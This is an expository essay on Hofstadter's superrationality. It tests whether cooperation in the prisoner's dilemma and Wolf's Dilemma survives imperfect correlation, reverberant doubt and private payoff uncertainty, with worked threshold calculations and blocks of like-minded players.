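# Can a formal theory make superrational cooperation stable?

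## Hofstadter's argument for cooperating and the objection that it is unstable

Superrationality is a way of reasoning about games that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed in a 1983 *Scientific American* column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). A superrational player reasons that the other players, being equally rational, will reach the same conclusion, and so makes the choice that would be best if all of them made it. In conventional game theory, a player looks for the best reply to whatever the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma, conventional players all defect, while superrational players all cooperate and each earn more.

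Most game theorists reject Hofstadter's method. Some people who like it worry that it is unstable, because if cooperation depends on everybody reasoning perfectly, a slight lapse by anyone might make it collapse. Hofstadter's essays alone don't specify enough to tell whether it would.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran the first experiment on the game in early 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker then made up the story about two prisoners to explain it to an audience of psychologists. Without the story, the game is this. Two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or to defect. With the payoffs that Hofstadter used, in dollars, they earn:

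| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 each | 0 for you, 5 for the other |
| **You defect** | 5 for you, 0 for the other | 1 each |

In the one-shot version, the players meet only once. That rules out the usual reasons to cooperate with a selfish partner, such as reputation and fear of retaliation.

The case for defecting is that it strictly dominates cooperating, meaning that it gives you a higher payoff whatever the other player does. If the other player cooperates, you get 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that this argument requires you to know only your own payoffs, and nothing about the other player's wishes, intelligence or plans.

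Game theorists also make this point using the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy while the others stay fixed. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could switch to defecting and move from 3 to 5. An outcome with one cooperator and one defector is not an equilibrium either, because the cooperator could switch and move from 0 to 1. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, so two players who follow the standard advice get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Flood and Dresher apparently took an interest in the game because they thought this result was a counterexample to the idea that the equilibria of a game are its natural solutions.

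### Two ways of judging an act

The dominance argument compares cooperating and defecting while holding the other player's choice fixed. Holding it fixed seems harmless when the other player is a stranger, but is contentious when the other player is a psychological twin, someone who thinks exactly as you do, and both of you know it.

Evidential decision theorists judge an act by the outcomes they expect given that they perform it, so correlation between the players' choices matters. For them, the value of cooperating is 3 times the probability that the other player cooperates given that you do, since cooperating while the other defects is worth 0. The value of defecting is 5 times the probability that the other cooperates given that you defect, plus 1 times the probability that the other defects given that you do. A perfect twin always makes the same choice as you, so cooperating is worth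 3 and defecting is worth 1, and an evidential decision theorist cooperates.

Causal decision theorists judge an act only by what it causes, not by its correlation with another player's choice. Your twin is in another room, where nothing you do has any effect, so the probability *q* that the twin cooperates is the same whichever act you pick. Cooperating is then worth 3*q*, and defecting is worth 5*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 4*q*. Defecting is worth 1 + *q* more, whatever *q* is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Decision Theory* calls cooperating with a twin "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a sign of a good outcome but does nothing to bring one about.

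The same dispute arises in Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in a closed box if it predicted you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted you would also take a second box, which holds a thousand dollars. Evidential decision theorists take only the closed box, while causal decision theorists take both. David Lewis observed in 1979 that a prisoner's dilemma between twins is a Newcomb problem for each of them. When critics object that one-boxers end up richer, causal decision theorists reply that the set-up rewards irrationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each view still has committed supporters.

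### The argument that rational players choose alike

The argument that players should cooperate because they are alike predates Hofstadter. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, traces it to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, who made it in 1966 without pressing it hard, and to a 1977 discussion by the philosopher Lawrence Davis. Hofstadter later named it superrationality and gave it its most vivid form.

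Hofstadter starts from the claim that a valid argument must convince every rational thinker, or else it is only a matter of taste. If reasoning alone settles what to do in the prisoner's dilemma, then every ideal reasoner who faces the same game will choose the same move. The game is symmetric, so "the same move" makes sense, and either all of them cooperate or all of them defect. This rules out the mixed outcomes, including the tempting one where one player alone collects 5. The players then have to compare only the 3 each gets if all cooperate with the 1 each gets if all defect. Each player prefers 3 and can see that the others are making the same comparison, so they all cooperate.

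Hofstadter checks whether a player could do better by rolling dice to decide. If both players cooperate with the same probability *p*, they both cooperate with probability *p*² and earn 3, they both defect with probability (1 − *p*)² and earn 1, and each is the lone defector with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and earns 5. Each player's expected payoff is therefore 1 + 3*p* − *p*², which keeps rising from 1 at *p* = 0 to 3 at *p* = 1, so cooperating with certainty is best.

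Hofstadter's argument requires more than rational players. They must also rely on one another's rationality, on one another's reliance, and so on without end. Hofstadter captures this regress in a deliberately circular definition: a superrational thinker is one who, in working out what to do, takes into account that everyone in the group is also a superrational thinker. He compares this to renormalization in physics, where an electron's behaviour already includes its interactions with particles whose behaviour includes electrons, and nature resolves the infinite regress all at once. The definition also limits his advice. He does not recommend cooperating with just anybody, and he says outright that a player who regards the others' decisions as independent of his own should defect.

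To many readers this sounded like magic, as if one player's decision could affect another's across the country. Hofstadter replies that if a schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California each divide 507 by 13, both will write 39. Neither has influenced the other; they agree because arithmetic is the same in both places. He extends the example to players whose answers are already sealed in envelopes. A pupil who first gets 49, then finds her mistake and writes 39, does not think she has changed the answers in the other envelopes, only her opinion of what they contain. Hofstadter says a player who leans towards defecting and then reasons her way to cooperating is in the same position, and that "choice" is a misleading word for what she is doing.

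The comparison with arithmetic shows that Hofstadter's argument doesn't rely on magic. Choices can be correlated without one causing the other, and even a firm causal decision theorist accepts that twins will act alike. But the answer to 507 ÷ 13 is 39 whatever pupils expect each other to write, while cooperating is the right answer in the dilemma only if one expects others to find it right too. Hofstadter came to see this himself, and in a postscript he wondered whether his faith in the argument was like faith in a sentence that asserts its own truth, which can be taken as either true or false without contradiction.

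Hal Finney, a software developer who had once followed Hofstadter's advice in a magazine contest, accepted the premise that rational players will act alike but drew the opposite conclusion. In *Superrationality*, Finney (2006) argued that both players will defect, because dominance rules out cooperating before anyone compares "all cooperate" with "all defect". The game theorist Ken Binmore rejects that comparison altogether. In *Why all the fuss?*, Binmore (2015) recalls being asked as a child what would happen if everybody behaved as he did, and thinking, "I am not everybody; I am just me." The logician Raymond Smullyan told Hofstadter that he would defect even against his own clone.

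Finney and Hofstadter agree that rational players will do the same thing, but they reason in a different order. Hofstadter first limits the options to the two outcomes in which the players act alike, then picks the better one. Finney first eliminates the dominated act, then notes that the result is symmetric. The universality of reason cannot settle which procedure is right, because all rational players could follow either one. Settling it requires a rule that tells a player which comparison to make.

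### Twenty letters

Before publishing, Hofstadter tried the dilemma on twenty friends. He sent each a letter asking for a single reply, C or D, which would count as that friend's move against each of the other nineteen. *Scientific American* provided the prize money. Everyone would get $57 if all twenty cooperated and $19 if all twenty defected. If only one defected, that person would get $95 and the others $54 each. Hofstadter told the recipients to consult nobody, to answer by telephone on the day the letter came, and to aim for as much money as possible for themselves, without caring whether they beat anyone else.

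Fourteen players defected and six cooperated. Each defector received $5 from each of the six cooperators and $1 from each of the thirteen other defectors, for a total of $43. Each cooperator received $3 from each of the other five, for a total of $15, which is less than the $19 each player would have earned if everyone had defected. These figures also illustrate dominance, since a defector who switched to cooperating while the other nineteen kept their choices would have dropped from $43 to $18.

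The respondents' explanations are more informative than the count. The physicist Sidney Nagel lost sleep over the letter and wanted to cooperate, but defected because, he reasoned, nothing he did could affect what anyone else did. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, whose own work shows that cooperation does well in repeated play, saw no reason to cooperate in a single round. Martin Gardner compared the problem to Newcomb's and reluctantly defected. Hofstadter thought those who cooperated did so for the wrong reasons. One had flipped a coin. The philosopher Daniel Dennett likened defecting to swindling someone by selling them the Brooklyn Bridge, and said he would prefer to be the buyer. Another man did not want an international journal to record him as a defector.

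Scott Buresh came closest to the argument Hofstadter was hoping for. He assumed that the others would go through the same mental struggle as he had, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, and concluded that about a third of the twenty players would cooperate. The true share was 30 percent. He then worked out his best reply to six or seven cooperators, and defected. Buresh used the correlation between his reasoning and the others' to predict their choices, but ignored it when making his own.

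Hofstadter's argument applies to players who know one another to be superrational. The players in his experiment plainly did not, so the 14–6 result does not refute it. The letter told them only that they were all "about equally bright", and Hofstadter later wished he had added a paragraph saying that everyone was to decide by reason alone and that everyone had been told so. Twenty of his friends are also a small and peculiar sample. But he had expected a majority to cooperate, and the result does count against any hope that intelligent people will, unprompted, correlate their choices as the argument requires.

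### The objection from stability

In April 2012 the writer gwern posted a link to a transcription of the essays on LessWrong, a discussion forum devoted largely to rationality. Among the comments under gwern's *Hofstadter's Superrationality* (2012) was one by a user called brilee, who said that the argument brought to mind the logistic equation:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)

Here *x* is a quantity between 0 and 1, *t* is time, and the left-hand side is the rate at which *x* changes. The rate is zero at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, so these are equilibrium points, where a system that starts there stays there. Everywhere in between, the rate is positive and *x* grows. If a small push moves the system from 1 to 0.99, it climbs back to 1, so 1 is stable. But 0 is unstable, because a system pushed from 0 to 0.01 moves further away, slowly at first and then faster. It passes one half after about 4.6 units of time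 and reaches 0.99 after about 9.2. A smaller push only delays this. Starting from 0.001, the system takes about 6.9 units to pass one half and then continues toward 1.

In brilee's analogy, superrational cooperation is at *x* = 0 and universal defection is at *x* = 1. Any departure from superrationality, "however slight", would then lead the players to defect. If that were right, Hofstadter's solution would be correct but have no practical use, since no real group of reasoners is perfectly superrational.

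But brilee offered the equation as an analogy and did not derive it from the game. The comment does not specify whether *x* measures the share of players who defect, the probability that one player defects, or the strength of someone's doubts. The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 do not appear in the equation, and a one-shot game has no period over which defection could spread. Deriving such an equation would require describing a process, such as a population whose members copy whichever strategy has had the highest payoffs, and showing that the equation describes how it changes. Until somebody does that, the logistic equation illustrates instability but gives no evidence that superrational cooperation is unstable.

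gwern answered that Hofstadter already had a term for the phenomenon, "reverberant doubt". This is a small doubt about others that grows because each player assumes everyone else shares it. The link to Hofstadter's own text gives the objection more weight, because the doubt grows through the same assumption of likeness that the case for cooperating relies on. Still, it does not carry over automatically, since Hofstadter coined the term for another game, Wolf's Dilemma, which he took care to distinguish from this one.

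Another commenter, Nisan, was unpersuaded and felt that this was "not the way it should work in a worked-out theory". Nisan gave no argument but added that someone might write a post about it one day.

The remark is a hunch, but a formal theory would let us check it. Hofstadter "did not publish a full theory of superrationality", according to LessWrong's reference page on the subject; he worked through particular games and trusted readers to grasp the idea. A full theory would have to begin by defining the correlation between players. Hofstadter treats it as complete or absent, which doesn't cover a player who is probably, or mostly, like oneself. The choice of definition can also make cooperation fragile. In an early model by Howard, computer programs cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, so a few extra spaces in one line of code end cooperation between two programs that otherwise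 work identically.

The theory would also need a decision rule, because Finney and Hofstadter start from the same correlation and recommend opposite acts. With both, a proof could settle the dispute between brilee and Nisan. One would specify a small departure, such as a one percent chance that the other player reasons differently, and work out whether the players' best choice stays the same, shifts slightly, or shifts completely to defection.

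## Deciding which kinds of stability to demand

brilee and Nisan disagreed about whether superrational cooperation is stable, but neither of them defined "stable". Cooperation can break down in several unrelated ways, and a theory that prevents one kind of breakdown may do nothing about the others. At least six failures could reasonably be called instability, and each suggests a test.

| Failure | Test |
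|---|---|
| One player deviates alone | Hold everyone else's choice fixed. Does anyone gain by switching? |
| The correlation is imperfect | Let there be a small chance that the other player reasons differently. Is cooperating still the best choice? |
| Doubt feeds on itself | Give every player a small doubt about the others, and let each respond to the fact that everyone has it. Does the doubt fade or grow? |
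| Defectors enter a population | Add a few defectors to a population of cooperators in which higher earners multiply faster. Do the defectors spread? |
| Reflection dissolves the correlation | Let a player who expects everyone to cooperate think again. Does she still cooperate? |
| Several equilibria exist | Keep the players from communicating. Can each work out which equilibrium the others will play? |

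In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can gain by deviating alone from mutual cooperation, but not from mutual defection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls mutual defection the game's only strict Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which either player would lose by deviating alone. The universality of reason cannot change that. A defender of cooperation has to argue either that unilateral deviation is the wrong test for correlated players, because the other player's choice would not stay fixed, or that the players should be in a different game, where cooperation passes the test.

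brilee's claim that any lapse would be fatal, "however slight", is about imperfect correlation. We can't demand that cooperation survive every loss of correlation, since Hofstadter himself tells players with independent choices to defect. A fairer demand is for some margin, so that cooperating remains the best choice as long as the correlation is strong enough, even if it isn't perfect.

brilee's logistic equation looks more like a model of defectors entering a population. The members of a population don't need to doubt one another, or even to think, so showing that doubt fades would not show that defectors die out.

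Hofstadter called his solution a "benign circle of logic", but the circle confirms an expectation of defection just as well as one of cooperation. A full theory must therefore explain why players should expect cooperation rather than defection.

### Wolf's Dilemma

The idea of reverberant doubt comes from a game invented by Bob Wolf, a mathematician specialising in logic who had argued for defecting in the experiment with the letters. Twenty people from the same high school class sit in separate cubicles, each facing a button. They have ten minutes to think, then ten seconds to push it or refrain. Anyone who pushes gets $100, whatever the others do. Those who refrain get $1,000 each if nobody pushes, and nothing if anybody does.

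Hofstadter thought it obvious that one should refrain. Wolf said he would push, even if he knew that the other nineteen were logicians.

A player who pushes while everyone else refrains cuts her winnings from $1,000 to $100, and a player who refrains while everyone else pushes loses her $100. Both outcomes are therefore strict equilibria, and the lone-deviation test can't distinguish between them.

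Hofstadter feared that players could reason themselves out of cooperating. A player who means not to push the button realises that one of the twenty might waver, and this makes her waver very slightly. She then reflects that if she is wavering, everyone else probably is too, which is much worse than one waverer. Now it seems likely that somebody will push, so pushing looks like the only sensible choice, and she assumes the others must be thinking the same. Hofstadter added that clever players would see the danger sooner, so a group of "amiable slowpokes" might be likelier to collect the $1,000 than a group of sharp logicians.

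But the payoffs do not justify the slide. Suppose each of the other nineteen refrains with probability *p*, independently of the rest. Refraining then has an expected value of 1,000*p*¹⁹ dollars, which beats pushing if *p*¹⁹ is greater than 0.1, or *p* is greater than about 0.886. So a player should refrain as long as each of the others has less than about an 11.4 percent chance of pushing.

| Chance that each other player pushes | Value of refraining |
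|---|---|
| 0% | $1,000 |
| 1% | $826 |
| 5% | $377 |
| 10% | $135 |
| 12% | $88 |

When a player realises that each player has a 1 percent chance of wavering, she should conclude that refraining is worth $826 and refrain. The others can do the same calculation, which should reassure her further. A 1 percent doubt about each person is enough to make refraining the worse choice only once there are 231 players.

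Assuming independence makes refraining harder to justify here. If the other nineteen were so alike that they would all do the same thing, refraining would be the better choice as long as the chance that they refrain was above 10 percent.

### What makes doubt grow

A small doubt leads to certain pushing only if something amplifies it. One rule that would do so is for each player to push with a probability equal to the chance that at least one of the others will. If everyone starts with a 1 percent chance of pushing, the chance that at least one of the other nineteen pushes is 17 percent. If everyone then pushes with a 17 percent chance, it rises to 97 percent. If everyone starts at one in 100,000, the chance still reaches 73 percent after four rounds and near certainty after five. Under this rule, zero doubt is an unstable equilibrium and total doubt is a stable one, as in brilee's analogy.

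But no player who wants money would follow the rule, because it makes her behaviour depend on her anxiety instead of her payoffs. Under the rule, she would push with 17 percent probability when refraining is worth $826 and pushing is worth $100.

The economist Thomas Schelling found the same gap between fear and calculation a quarter of a century before Hofstadter. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), he asked whether two rational sides could reason their way into a war that neither wanted. In his example, a householder with a gun meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he fears that the other is about to.

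In the version in *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) gave each side 1 if neither attacks and 0 if both do, while a lone attacker gets 0.5 and the victim loses 0.5. He supposed that each side has a known probability of attacking irrationally. If that probability is 20 percent for both, planning not to attack is worth 0.64 and planning to attack is worth 0.4, given that the other side also plans not to attack, so both sides hold back. At 80 percent the values are 0.04 and 0.1, so both attack. The better plan changes at 50 percent, and below that the two sides' fears do not compound.

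Schelling could make fear grow step by step only by changing how the players respond to it. If nervousness makes the householder more likely to shoot by accident, the burglar has more to fear, becomes more nervous, and frightens the householder further. Governments that calculate their moves can get into a similar spiral through their warning systems. A government that fears attack may set its system to react to weaker evidence, which raises the chance of a false alarm and gives the other government a reason to do the same.

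### How private uncertainty can start the slide

Game theorists later used "global games", in which each player sees the payoffs with a slight private error, to show that doubt can cascade even among players who are neither nervous nor careless. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) applies this method to games in which each player chooses between a safe payoff and a risky one that depends on how many others take the same risk. Wolf's Dilemma is the case where the risky choice gives the higher payoff only if everyone makes it.

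Suppose the payment for pushing could have been anything from a small loss to more than $1,000, and each player sees a figure that may be off by up to a dollar. A player who sees more than $1,000 should push whatever the others do. A player who sees $999.90 would be better off if everyone refrained, but at least one of the other nineteen quite likely sees more than $1,000 and pushes, so she should push too. A player who sees a slightly lower figure then has a reason to push, and so on downwards. The same reasoning works upwards from payments below zero, where refraining is best whatever the others do.

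The two chains of reasoning meet at a dividing figure, above which everyone pushes and below which everyone refrains. A player who sees exactly this figure expects each of the others to refrain if that player's figure is lower than hers. Since all the errors come from the same distribution, and she has no hint about whether her own is high or low, her figure is equally likely to have any rank among the *N* figures, so the number of others who refrain is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *N* − 1. The probability that they all refrain is therefore 1/*N*, which makes refraining worth 1,000/*N* dollars to her.

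Under this belief, refraining is worth $50 with twenty players, so everyone pushes for the $100 payment. With two players, refraining is worth $500, so both refrain. Behavior switches at ten players, where the two acts are worth the same. The size of the errors doesn't matter, as long as there are some.

Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, call this even-handed belief "Laplacian", after Pierre-Simon Laplace, who recommended treating unknown possibilities as equally likely. They point out that a player can find the right act without following the long chain of reasoning, by estimating the payoffs, treating every possible share of others refraining as equally likely, and choosing the best reply. When the player's estimate is away from the dividing figure, this belief is wrong, but the best reply to it is still the right act.

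Another way to find the switch is to start with twenty people pushing and change them to refraining one at a time. Each of the first nineteen loses $100 by changing and the last gains $900, for a total loss of $1,000. For *N* players, the total gain is 1,000 − 100*N* dollars, which is positive only when *N* is below ten. Morris and Shin report that the equilibrium favoured by this kind of sum is robust to private information. However one adds that information, if the stated payoffs are almost certainly right, there is still an equilibrium in which the players almost always make the favoured choice.

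### When the argument applies

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The players must think it possible that pushing is best whatever the others do, and also possible that refraining is.
- Their errors must be private, independent and drawn from the same distribution. In the simplest version, all payments in the range must also be equally likely beforehand, though Morris and Shin show that this stops mattering as the errors shrink.
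- Refraining must not become less attractive as more people refrain.
- The players must eliminate bad choices for as many steps as it takes, and know that the others will do so too.

The last assumption is demanding. If no error exceeds a dollar, two players' figures differ by at most $2, so each step of reasoning lowers the figure at which players must push by at most $2. Getting from $1,000 down to $100 takes at least 450 steps. Players who stop after ten steps have no proof that they must push at $100, which gives some support to Hofstadter's remark about slowpokes.

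Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, had already shown that players can know that they know, through any finite number of levels, and still be in a very different situation from one of common knowledge, where the levels never end. Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, argues that coordinating would be rational, and that players fail to coordinate in such models because the models wrongly assume they have common knowledge of their own rationality. Hofstadter can't easily use this reply, because he defines superrational players by an endless chain of reliance on one another.

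It also matters whether the players learn about the payoffs privately. Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, acknowledge the criticism that sufficiently precise public information can restore multiple equilibria. In Wolf's story everyone is told the same payoffs, $100 and $1,000, so the cascade needs some other private uncertainty, perhaps about how much the money is worth. The exact form of the errors matters less. *Coordination and Continuous Stochastic Choice* derives the same uniform belief when players choose what information to acquire, provided they cannot perfectly distinguish arbitrarily close situations.

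Doubts about individual people have a different effect. Van Damme and Carlsson also consider a hunt in which each hunter has a small, independent chance of meeting a hare too tempting to ignore. In Wolf's Dilemma, each player would have a small chance of having a private reason to push. Refraining is then still an equilibrium for everyone else under the condition already calculated, which for twenty players allows a chance of up to 11.4 percent each. According to van Damme and Carlsson, the right kind of uncertainty to model depends on the particular situation.

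They also compare their answer with three rules for choosing between equilibria, one by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, one by Werner Güth and B. Kalkofen, and one by Güth alone. All four rules agree when there are two players. Applied to Wolf's Dilemma with twenty, they disagree:

| Rule | Belief about the other nineteen | Value of refraining | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private payoff errors | Any number from 0 to 19 is equally likely to refrain | $50 | Push |
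| Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance | Each refrains with probability 0.9, independently | $135 | Refrain |
| Güth and Kalkofen's resistance rule | Each refrains with probability 0.5, independently | Less than 1 cent | Push |
| Güth's deviation rule | All nineteen do the same thing, with even odds | $500 | Refrain |

The rules differ mainly in how correlated they assume the other players' choices to be, which a theory of superrationality must also specify. One could instead pick the equilibrium that is better for everyone, but Van Damme and Carlsson reply that the arguments for doing so come close to assuming that the players are rational as a group.

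A larger group can make people less cautious. Hofstadter also describes a Russian roulette version in which everyone who pushes has a 10 percent chance of dying, and everyone who refrains has a 1 in *k*² chance, where *k* is the number of people who refrain. Refraining is safer if at least four people do it. Under the uniform belief, the average risk from refraining is about 8 percent in a group of twenty, so refraining is safer than pushing. In a group of fifteen or fewer, the average risk is above 10 percent, so pushing is safer. De Sinopoli, Ferraris and Meroni (2026), in *Group size as selection device*, find a similar emboldening effect in games where success requires a critical mass and players are unsure how large the group will be. Experimenters have found that group size affects people's choices in coordination games too.

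### Hope and fear in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, defecting against an independent player is better however much you doubt that they will cooperate, even if you have no doubt at all. If they cooperate with probability *q*, defecting gives you a payoff 1 + *q* higher than cooperating does. Doubt therefore reduces the advantage of defecting, from 2 when you are certain the other will cooperate to 1.99 when you have a 1 percent doubt and 1 when you are certain they will defect. Slight private errors about the payoffs change nothing either, because anyone who sees figures close to 5, 3, 1 and 0 can eliminate cooperating at the first step.

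Hofstadter describes the difference as one between hope and fear of asymmetry. In the prisoner's dilemma, the hope that the other player will cooperate tempts players to defect, since that would pay them 5 instead of 3. In Wolf's Dilemma, players push because they fear that somebody else will push while they refrain. Nobody hopes to be the only one to push, since that pays $100 instead of $1,000.

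Fear also gives players some reason to defect in the prisoner's dilemma, since a player who expects the other to defect can get 1 instead of 0 by defecting too. But reassurance removes only the fear, and the hope of getting 5 instead of 3 by defecting against a cooperator remains. If a lone defector got 2 instead of 5, that hope would disappear, and cooperating would be the best choice whenever the other player was more than 50 percent likely to cooperate. Doubt would then matter as it does in Wolf's Dilemma. With the real payoffs, a player who completely trusts an independent player to cooperate still gains 2 by defecting.

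gwern's comparison of brilee's worry to reverberant doubt therefore does not fit a prisoner's dilemma between independent players. A player who cooperates for Hofstadter's reasons can still have a doubt that matters, but it is about whether the other player's choice is really tied to her own. Whether a small doubt of that kind is enough to make her defect depends on how much correlation the payoffs require.

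## Calculating how much correlation cooperation needs

Suppose the other player will probably, but not certainly, make the same choice as you. Let *p* be the probability that your choices match, and assume for now that it is the same whether you cooperate or defect. For a perfect twin, *p* is 1. An evidential decision theorist can use *p* to calculate the expected value of each act and find how low *p* can go before defecting becomes better.

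Game theorists have standard letters for the four payoffs. *T*, the temptation, is what a lone defector gets (5). *R*, the reward, is what mutual cooperators get (3). *P*, the punishment, is what mutual defectors get (1), and *S*, the sucker's payoff, is what a lone cooperator gets (0). If you cooperate, you get *R* when the other player matches you and *S* otherwise. If you defect, you get *P* when the other player matches you and *T* otherwise:

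Value of cooperating = *pR* + (1 − *p*)*S*

Value of defecting = *pP* + (1 − *p*)*T*

Cooperating is better when the first value is larger. Rearranging gives

*p*(*R* − *P*) > (1 − *p*)(*T* − *S*)

and so

*p* > (*T* − *S*) / (*T* − *S* + *R* − *P*)

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating pays more on average than defecting if the probability that the two players' choices match is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. Cooperating gets you 2 more than defecting when the choices match (3 instead of 1) and 5 less when they don't (0 instead of 5), so the odds of a match have to be better than 5 to 2.

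| Match probability | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 99% | 2.97 | 1.04 |
| 90% | 2.70 | 1.40 |
| 80% | 2.40 | 1.80 |
| 71.4% (5/7) | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| 60% | 1.80 | 2.60 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 3.00 |

brilee thought that any departure from superrationality, however slight, would lead to defection. For an evidential decision theorist with a fixed *p*, that is wrong. A 1 percent chance of a mismatch cuts the advantage of cooperating from 2 to 1.93.

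Every prisoner's dilemma leaves some margin of this kind, because *R* is always greater than *P*, which keeps the threshold below 100 percent. But the margin can be small. If mutual defectors got 2.90 each instead of 1, the threshold would be 98 percent, and a mismatch rate of 2 in 100 would end cooperation.

The margin can also be huge. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) lets each player take a thousand dollars or leave it, and gives each a million if the other leaves theirs. The formula then gives a threshold of 0.5005, the figure Lewis reached, so someone who predicts your choice only slightly better than a coin toss is similar enough.

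### What an unmatched player does

The figure of 5/7 assumes that a player who doesn't match you would defect if you cooperated and cooperate if you defected. A more natural assumption is that the other player either shares your reasoning, so that your choices are linked, or chooses independently of you. Let *p* now be the probability that the choices are linked.

Suppose an untied player always defects. If you cooperate, you get 3 when there is a tie, which has probability *p*, and 0 otherwise, so your expected payoff is 3*p*. If you defect, you get 1, because the other player defects whether or not there is a tie. Cooperating is therefore better when *p* is above 1/3.

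Now suppose an untied player always cooperates. If you cooperate, so does the other player, and you get 3 for certain. If you defect, you get 1 when there is a tie and 5 otherwise, so your expected payoff is 5 − 4*p*. Cooperating is better when *p* is above 1/2.

| If not matched, the other player | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Cooperate if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the opposite | 3*p* | 5 − 4*p* | 5/7 |
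| Defects regardless | 3*p* | 1 | 1/3 |
| Cooperates regardless | 3 | 5 − 4*p* | 1/2 |

Two theorists could agree that *p* is 0.6 and still give opposite advice, because one assumes a contrary opponent and the other a stubborn one. A theory of superrationality therefore has to state both how likely an opponent is to be unmatched and what an unmatched opponent does.

*What if Alice is uncertain whether she and Bob are decision-entangled?*, an appendix to a LessWrong post, covers the cases in between. If an untied player cooperates with probability Γ, the threshold for *p* is (1 + Γ)/(3 + Γ), which rises from 1/3 to 1/2 as Γ goes from 0 to 1. If untied players cooperate 30 percent of the time, as Hofstadter's friends did, the threshold is about 39 percent.

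The 5/7 threshold differs from the other two partly because the first calculation counts every match, including accidental ones. Two people flipping separate coins, for example, will match half the time. If the other player is tied to you with probability 3/7 and otherwise flips a coin, they will match you 5/7 of the time whichever act you choose, so the expected values are the same as in the first calculation. You can therefore use the 5/7 threshold without believing in contrary opponents.

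The rest of the difference comes from the payoffs. Cooperating lowers your payoff by 1 against a defector (0 instead of 1) but by 2 against a cooperator (3 instead of 5), so the more likely an untied player is to cooperate, the more you lose by cooperating. If a lone defector got 4 instead of 5, cooperating would lower your payoff by 1 in both cases, and the threshold would be 1/3 for any Γ.

The appendix leaves open how a player should estimate Γ. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) looked at how language models reasoned when told how similar the other player was. The models usually assumed that a player who didn't match would defect, but in a few cases they assumed that the player would do the opposite. The paper's own equilibrium concept instead assumes that anyone who doesn't follow you in changing strategy sticks to the old one.

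Assuming that outsiders defect makes sense for conventional game theorists, but less sense for people like Daniel Dennett, who cooperated in Hofstadter's experiment because it felt better.

### Blocks of players in a larger group

In a comment on gwern's post, the LessWrong user orthonormal considered groups in which only some players reason as you do. Orthonormal would cooperate with copies of themselves, but defect against traditional game theorists and against people who cooperate because they think it is moral, since neither group reasons from symmetry. In a mixed group, you are in effect choosing only for the players who reason as you do, so the right choice depends on how many of them there are, what the others will do, and the payoffs.

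orthonormal didn't do the sums, but they are easy for Hofstadter's game, in which each of twenty players sends in one letter that counts against all nineteen others. Say the block has *k* members, including you, and everyone outside it defects. If the block cooperates, you get 3 from each of the other *k* − 1 members and nothing from anyone else. If the block defects, all twenty players defect and you get 19. Cooperating pays if

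3(*k* − 1) > 19

Players in a block of seven get 18 each, which falls just short, while players in a block of eight get 21 each. So eight like-minded players out of twenty are enough, even if the other twelve all take advantage of them.

Now suppose that *m* of the players outside the block cooperate unconditionally. If the block cooperates, you get 3 from each of the *k* − 1 other members and 3 from each of the *m* unconditional cooperators. If the block defects, you get 5 from each of those *m* players and 1 from each of the other 19 − *m*, which comes to 19 + 4*m*. The condition becomes

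3(*k* − 1) > 19 + *m*

| Unconditional cooperators outside the block | Smallest block for which cooperating pays |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | 8 |
| 2–4 | 9 |
| 5–7 | 10 |
| 8–9 | 11 |
| 10 or more | No block is large enough |

Kind outsiders make it harder to justify cooperating because they raise the value of defecting more than the value of cooperating. When an outsider switches from defecting to cooperating, a cooperating block member gets 3 instead of 0 from that person, a gain of 3, while a defecting block member gets 5 instead of 1, a gain of 4. Kind outsiders will cooperate whatever the block does, so the block doesn't need to win their cooperation, and by cooperating it gives up the chance to exploit them.

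Six of Hofstadter's twenty friends cooperated, all for the wrong reasons in his view. With six unconditional cooperators, the block would have needed at least ten members for its members to gain by cooperating. orthonormal concludes that defecting was the correct choice at the time, because hardly anyone was reasoning reflexively. But if the fourteen defectors had been a block, they would have got $57 each by cooperating, instead of the $43 each they got by defecting.

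The block sizes follow from the two-player thresholds. Your letter counts against nineteen people, so the share of them in your block, (*k* − 1)/19, takes the place of *p*. It must be above 1/3 if all the outsiders defect and above 1/2 if they all cooperate. You don't need to know who is in the block, because your winnings are the sum of nineteen separate games and only the expected number of members matters. If there is a 40 percent chance that all nineteen others reason as you do, and a 60 percent chance that none do and all defect, the expected number of other members is 7.6. This is more than the required 6⅓, so cooperating has the higher expected payoff.

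With different payoffs, the outsiders' choices would not affect how large the block must be. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* describes a version of the game in which each player either gives $2 to each of the nineteen others or takes $5. Cooperating costs a player $5 whatever anyone else does. A player in a block of *k* people who choose alike gains by cooperating if 2(*k* − 1) is more than 5, so a block of four is enough, whether the sixteen outsiders cooperate or defect.

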